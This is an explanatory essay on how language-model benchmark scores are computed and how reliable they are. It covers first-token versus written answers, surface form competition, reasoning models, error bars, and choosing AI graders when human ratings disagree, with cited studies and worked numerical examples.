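Developers would like to predict a large model's benchmark scores from those of smaller models. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, examined where this becomes difficult. They used five model families and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks, and followed each question through four steps:

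1. Take the log-probability of the right option among all possible outputs.
2. Exponentiate it to get a probability.
3. Divide by the total probability of the listed options.
4. Use the renormalised probabilities to compute accuracy or the Brier score.

At each step, they correlated the score on each question with the compute used to train the models. With log-probability as the score, about 90% of the questions in ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, had a correlation above 0.75. Step 2 leaves rank correlations unchanged because it preserves the order of the models. After step 3, only about 40% of questions had a correlation above 0.75. Switching to the Brier score made little further difference, but switching to accuracy lowered the correlations again. The other benchmarks showed a similar pattern.

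An invented question shows how renormalising can have this effect. The table gives the results for three models of increasing size:

| Measure | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the right option | −3.91 | −3.00 | −2.12 |
| Probability of the right option | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Probabilities of the wrong options | 0.01, 0.005, 0.005 | 0.13, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.06, 0.03, 0.03 |
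| Renormalised probability | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.34 | 0.99 | 0.34 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The probability of the right option rises steadily, but the medium model gives one wrong option a higher probability than the right one. Predicting the last three rows therefore requires predicting the probabilities of the wrong options too. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of right and wrong options usually rise together with compute. But for a given probability of the right option, the probability of the wrong ones can vary by several orders of magnitude.

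They also point out that the right option's probability often doesn't determine whether the model answers correctly. If that probability is 0.4 and three wrong options share the rest equally, the model is right, but if one wrong option gets the whole 0.6, the model is wrong. With four options, this happens only when the right option's renormalised probability is between 0.25 and 0.5, because below 0.25 some wrong option must be more probable, and above 0.5 no wrong option can be.

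The drop at step 3 is the most informative result because both scores are continuous, so a cutoff can't explain it. The further drop for accuracy is partly due to how correlation behaves when a score can only be right or wrong. Suppose models get a question wrong below some level of compute and right above it. If the models are evenly spaced and a share p of them get it right, the correlation between accuracy and the models' rank is √(3p(1 − p)). This is 0.87 when p is one half, but below 0.75 when p is less than a quarter or more than three quarters. Many questions could therefore fall below 0.75 even if their switching points were perfectly predictable.

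Log-probability is the most predictable of these scores, but in the invented example it improves from the small model to the medium model, which gives a wrong answer more probability than the correct answer.

### When the first token doesn't match the written answer

Scoring the first token assumes that it indicates what the model would go on to write. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, tested this on six chat models. They compared the most likely letter at the first token with the option in the written answer, which a trained classifier identified. These are the results on MMLU, where the prompt asked for a single letter:

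| Model | Questions where the two answers differ | Accuracy, written answer | Accuracy, first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama-2-13B | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Llama-2-70B | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 52.0% | 51.2% |
| Mistral-7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6% | 53.2% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |

As with compressed models, accuracy can be similar even when many of the answers differ. Mistral-7B v0.1's two accuracies are within a percentage point of each other, but its answers differ on about one question in seven.

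Such differences matter more in opinion surveys, where there are no right answers and the choices are the result. On 414 questions about public issues, the two methods disagreed 66.2% of the time for the smallest Llama model and 13.3% for the largest. Refusals caused only some of the disagreement. The first-token method was also sensitive to the prompt. When the prompt contained a sample question ending in "Answer: C", Llama-2-70B's most likely first letter was C about 85% of the time. When the prompt had no sample and told the model to start with a single letter, the figure was 32.1%. The written answers were spread more evenly across the options.

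*Look at the Text* (2024) likewise found that written answers changed less than first-token choices when the prompt changed. The exception was a Mistral model whose written answers usually matched its first-token choices, and there the two were about equally robust.

Written answers are the better measure of what a user will see, but they can understate a model's ability to tell the right option from the others. Llama-2-7B refused every question in MMLU's "moral scenarios" subject, so its written score there was zero regardless of that ability.

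### Probability split between wordings

Scoring the text of the options avoids the problem of the first letter, but a correct option can lose probability to a similar answer that isn't listed. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, give the example of a question about what a human should use to submerge himself in water, with the options "Coffee cup", "Whirlpool bath", "Cup" and "Puddle". A model may give most of its probability to "Bathtub", which is a good answer but not one of the options. "Whirlpool bath" can then score lower than "Puddle", even though the model strongly favours some kind of bath.

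They proposed dividing each option's probability by its probability after a short generic prompt:

score = P(option | question) ÷ P(option | "the answer is:")

Suppose "Whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.001 after the question and 0.00001 after the generic prompt, while "Puddle" has 0.01 and 0.002. After the question, "Puddle" is ten times as likely as "Whirlpool bath". But the question raised the probability of "Whirlpool bath" 100-fold and that of "Puddle" only 5-fold, so "Whirlpool bath" has the higher ratio and is the answer chosen.

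The table shows how the choice of score affected the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model, which had 175 billion parameters:

| Benchmark | Probability | Average log-probability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (science) | 33.2% | 43.8% | 58.0% |
| CommonsenseQA | 61.0% | 57.4% | 66.7% |
| ARC Easy (science) | 73.5% | 67.0% | 63.3% |
| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 57.6% | 77.2% | 53.5% |

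The ratio did best on most datasets, but no score was best on all of them. On OpenBookQA and HellaSwag, the gap between the best and worst scores was over 23 percentage points. All three scores use the model's probabilities and the same top-choice cutoff, so the gap comes entirely from how they rank the options.

A higher accuracy doesn't prove that the ratio fixed the problem of split wording, as Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, point out. They derived a condition under which split wording can't have changed the top choice:

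1 − (total probability of the listed options) < P(first) − P(second)

If "Whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "Puddle" has 0.35, only 0.10 remains for all other wordings. Even if all of that belonged to synonyms of "Puddle", that answer would reach only 0.45. If it all belonged to synonyms of "Whirlpool bath", the model's real probability for that answer would be 0.65. The top choice is therefore reliable here, but its measured probability may be too low by up to 0.10.

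Listing the options in the prompt shows the model which wording to use, so less probability is split between different wordings of the same answer. When the prompt also included two worked examples, this split could have affected at most 5% of the predictions of instruction-tuned models on each of three datasets. But for OPT-30B and a smaller GPT-3 model, listing the options substantially lowered accuracy, even though it raised the options' total probability.

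Splitting probability between wordings can also affect answers that the model writes freely. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) studied cases where a model's greedy first token was wrong, although the valid first tokens had a total probability of at least 0.2. If two valid first tokens each have probability 0.25 and a wrong one has 0.30, greedy decoding picks the wrong one, while sampling starts correctly half the time. Among these errors, the wrong token's average probability rose with model size in instruction-tuned models but stayed near 0.30 in base models. Competition between wordings alone is therefore less likely to explain the errors of the larger instruction-tuned models.

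### Models that reason before answering

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. The probability of an answer y to a question x is then a sum over every possible chain of reasoning z, as *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) writes it:

P(y | x) = Σ P(z | x) P(y | x, z)

Suppose 60% of a model's chains of thought end in answer B and 40% in answer C, and after each chain the model gives the answer it reached a probability of 0.99. The probability of B is then either 0.99 or 0.01 after any single chain, but it averages 0.60 over all chains. Estimating this average requires sampling many chains.

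*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) uses this kind of reading for two of its models. Each model generates its reasoning first, and the paper then takes the most likely answer letter, treating any letter outside the 20 most likely tokens as having zero probability. This is a reasonable way to extract an answer, and it avoids the problem in Rastogi's study, where the forced-letter method failed because a reasoning model never began with a letter. However, the probabilities describe the model's state after one particular chain of reasoning.

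*Multiple Choice Questions* (2025) found that models were more confident in their chosen option when they reasoned first. The increase was larger for wrong answers, and most models became less well calibrated, meaning their confidence matched their accuracy less closely. One would expect this if the reasoning already contained an answer and the final letter mostly repeated it.

By contrast, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* that reasoning models were better calibrated than their non-reasoning counterparts in 33 of 36 settings. The results need not conflict, because they studied the confidence that models express, not the probability of the final letter, which can be close to 1 even when the model writes that it is unsure.

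Reading the written answer can also introduce errors. *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (2025) shows that different extraction rules can record different answers from the same response. One rule recorded an answer from the model's reasoning and missed the final answer because of how it was formatted. For some models, evaluators have to use the written answer because providers don't release probabilities. *MORABLES* (2025) lists Claude 3.5, Gemini Flash 2.0 and several reasoning models among those whose probabilities were unavailable.

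### Sampling noise and differences between questions

When probabilities are available and match the model's answers, they can make an evaluation more precise. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a larger population. A model's average score then varies for two reasons, because another test would contain different questions and because the model might answer the same question differently next time. If x is the model's chance of getting a question right and n is the number of questions, then

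variance of the average score = [Var(x) + average of x(1 − x)] / n

The first term is the variance between questions, and the second is the sampling noise from drawing one answer to each. If x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the first term is 1/12 and the second is ½ − ⅓, or 1/6, so two thirds of the variance is sampling noise.

Scoring the question by the probability of the right answer removes the noise, because the score is x itself. Sampling K answers and averaging them divides the noise by K. The table applies this to a true/false test of 1,000 questions:

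| Method | Between questions | Sampling noise | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sampled answer | 1/12 | 1/6 | 1.6 points |
| Four sampled answers | 1/12 | 1/24 | 1.1 points |
| Probability of the right answer | 1/12 | 0 | 0.9 points |
| Greedy answer | 1/4 | 0 | 1.6 points |

Using probabilities here reduces the variance as much as tripling the number of questions. Greedy decoding also removes the sampling noise, but it rounds every x to 0 or 1, which triples the variance between questions. It can also change the average. If x is spread evenly between ⅓ and 1, sampled answers are right two thirds of the time and greedy answers three quarters of the time. Miller therefore advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, unless the aim is to study the model at that temperature.

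When two models answer the same questions, comparing them question by question reduces the variance further, because some questions are hard for both. If each model's scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the difference is half what it would be if the models had answered separate sets of questions.

Reading probabilities removes less noise when a model reasons before answering. In the example where 60% of chains lead to B, the probability of B after one chain varies almost as much as a sampled answer does, so reading it removes only about 4% of the noise. Miller recommends sampling several full answers instead. There is also little noise to remove if the model is nearly certain of its answer to every question, right or wrong.

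Lower variance doesn't help if the probabilities measure the wrong thing. For Llama-2-7B, accuracy based on the first token was 6.1 points lower than accuracy based on the written answer, and adding questions would not shrink that gap. Using probabilities also doesn't solve the problem of related questions, such as several about one passage. Miller found that accounting for such groups tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test.

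### Majority labels and rating distributions

Many tasks have no answer key, so researchers have people rate the outputs and often use the most common rating as the right one. Suppose 60% of raters call a comment toxic and 40% do not. Three AI graders, language models that rate other models' outputs, call it toxic with different probabilities:

| Grader | Probability of "toxic" | Matches the majority label | KL from human ratings to grader |
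|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.99 | yes | 1.175 |
| Y | 0.55 | yes | 0.005 |
| Z | 0.45 | no | 0.045 |

X is as good as Y and better than Z when measured by majority label, but it is by far the worst when measured by KL, because it gives almost no probability to a rating that 40% of people gave. Z's error matters more if the grader is used to make one decision about each comment, while X's error matters more if the grader is used to reflect how people would respond.

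A full distribution of ratings can still omit which answers each rater considers reasonable, because a rater who finds both "toxic" and "not toxic" reasonable usually has to pick one. Suppose half the raters of one comment consider only "toxic" reasonable and the other half only "not toxic", while every rater of another comment considers both reasonable and picks at random. Both comments get a 50–50 split, even though only half the raters would accept "toxic" for the first comment and all of them would for the second.

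*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of selecting an AI grader, using 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models as graders. Graders selected for their agreement with single-choice ratings performed up to 31% worse than those selected using the ratings that people would consider reasonable.

An earlier version of the study, with eight graders, describes the method in detail. Guerdan and colleagues asked each grader for a single rating and, separately, for every rating it considered reasonable, and sampled ten responses per item to each prompt. The human data contained only single ratings, so they had to model the rest. If β is the chance that someone who chose "not toxic" would also accept "toxic", then

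share who accept "toxic" = P(toxic) + β P(not toxic)

With 40% choosing "toxic" and β = 0.3, the share of people who accept "toxic" is 0.58. A filter that removes comments when at least half of people accept "toxic" would remove this one, although the majority label is "not toxic". They varied β over the range they had estimated from the graders, which was about 0.1 to 0.53 for judging the fluency of summaries.

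They then chose the best grader under each measure of agreement and tested each one on two tasks. The first was filtering, where they counted how often the grader and the human ratings led to the same decision. The second was estimating the share of outputs with a property such as toxicity.

On the toxicity task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first of eight graders by single-choice agreement, and Mistral Small ranked seventh. Mistral Small was the best grader for filtering, however, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's filtering decisions were 30% less consistent with the human ones than Mistral Small's. On one task about whether one sentence follows from another, choosing the grader by Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement between single labels, gave the same result as choosing it by the test of estimated shares.

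Among measures that use only single ratings, KL from the human ratings to the grader's did best overall. It was nearly as good as the authors' preferred measure until β reached about 0.2 to 0.3. Measures based on majority labels led to worse choices of grader even at small β. KL in the other direction was less reliable. For fluency, it ranked GPT-3.5 Turbo above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and using GPT-3.5 Turbo increased the error in the estimated share of fluent outputs by 28 percentage points.

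Their preferred measure is the mean squared difference between the shares of human and grader responses that accept each rating. Its advantage is partly built in, because both test jobs apply a cutoff to those same shares. The human shares are also simulated, with one β for all the items in a task. The study is therefore good evidence that the measure can change which grader ranks first, but weaker evidence about how often this happens with real raters. Collecting both kinds of rating from people would show how often it happens, and 100 items with both were enough for their method to work almost as well as with complete information. A simpler remedy is to add a "maybe" option with clear instructions for when to use it.

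An AI grader's ratings also form a distribution. When *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) sampled ten scores for each response, at least one score in five differed from that grader's most common score. Using only the most common score also produces ties. Suppose a grader gives one response scores of 3, 4 and 5 with probabilities of 0.10, 0.50 and 0.40, and gives another the same scores with probabilities of 0.45, 0.50 and 0.05. The most common score is 4 for both, but the means are 4.3 and 3.6. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that the mean consistently outperformed the most common score at predicting which text people would prefer.
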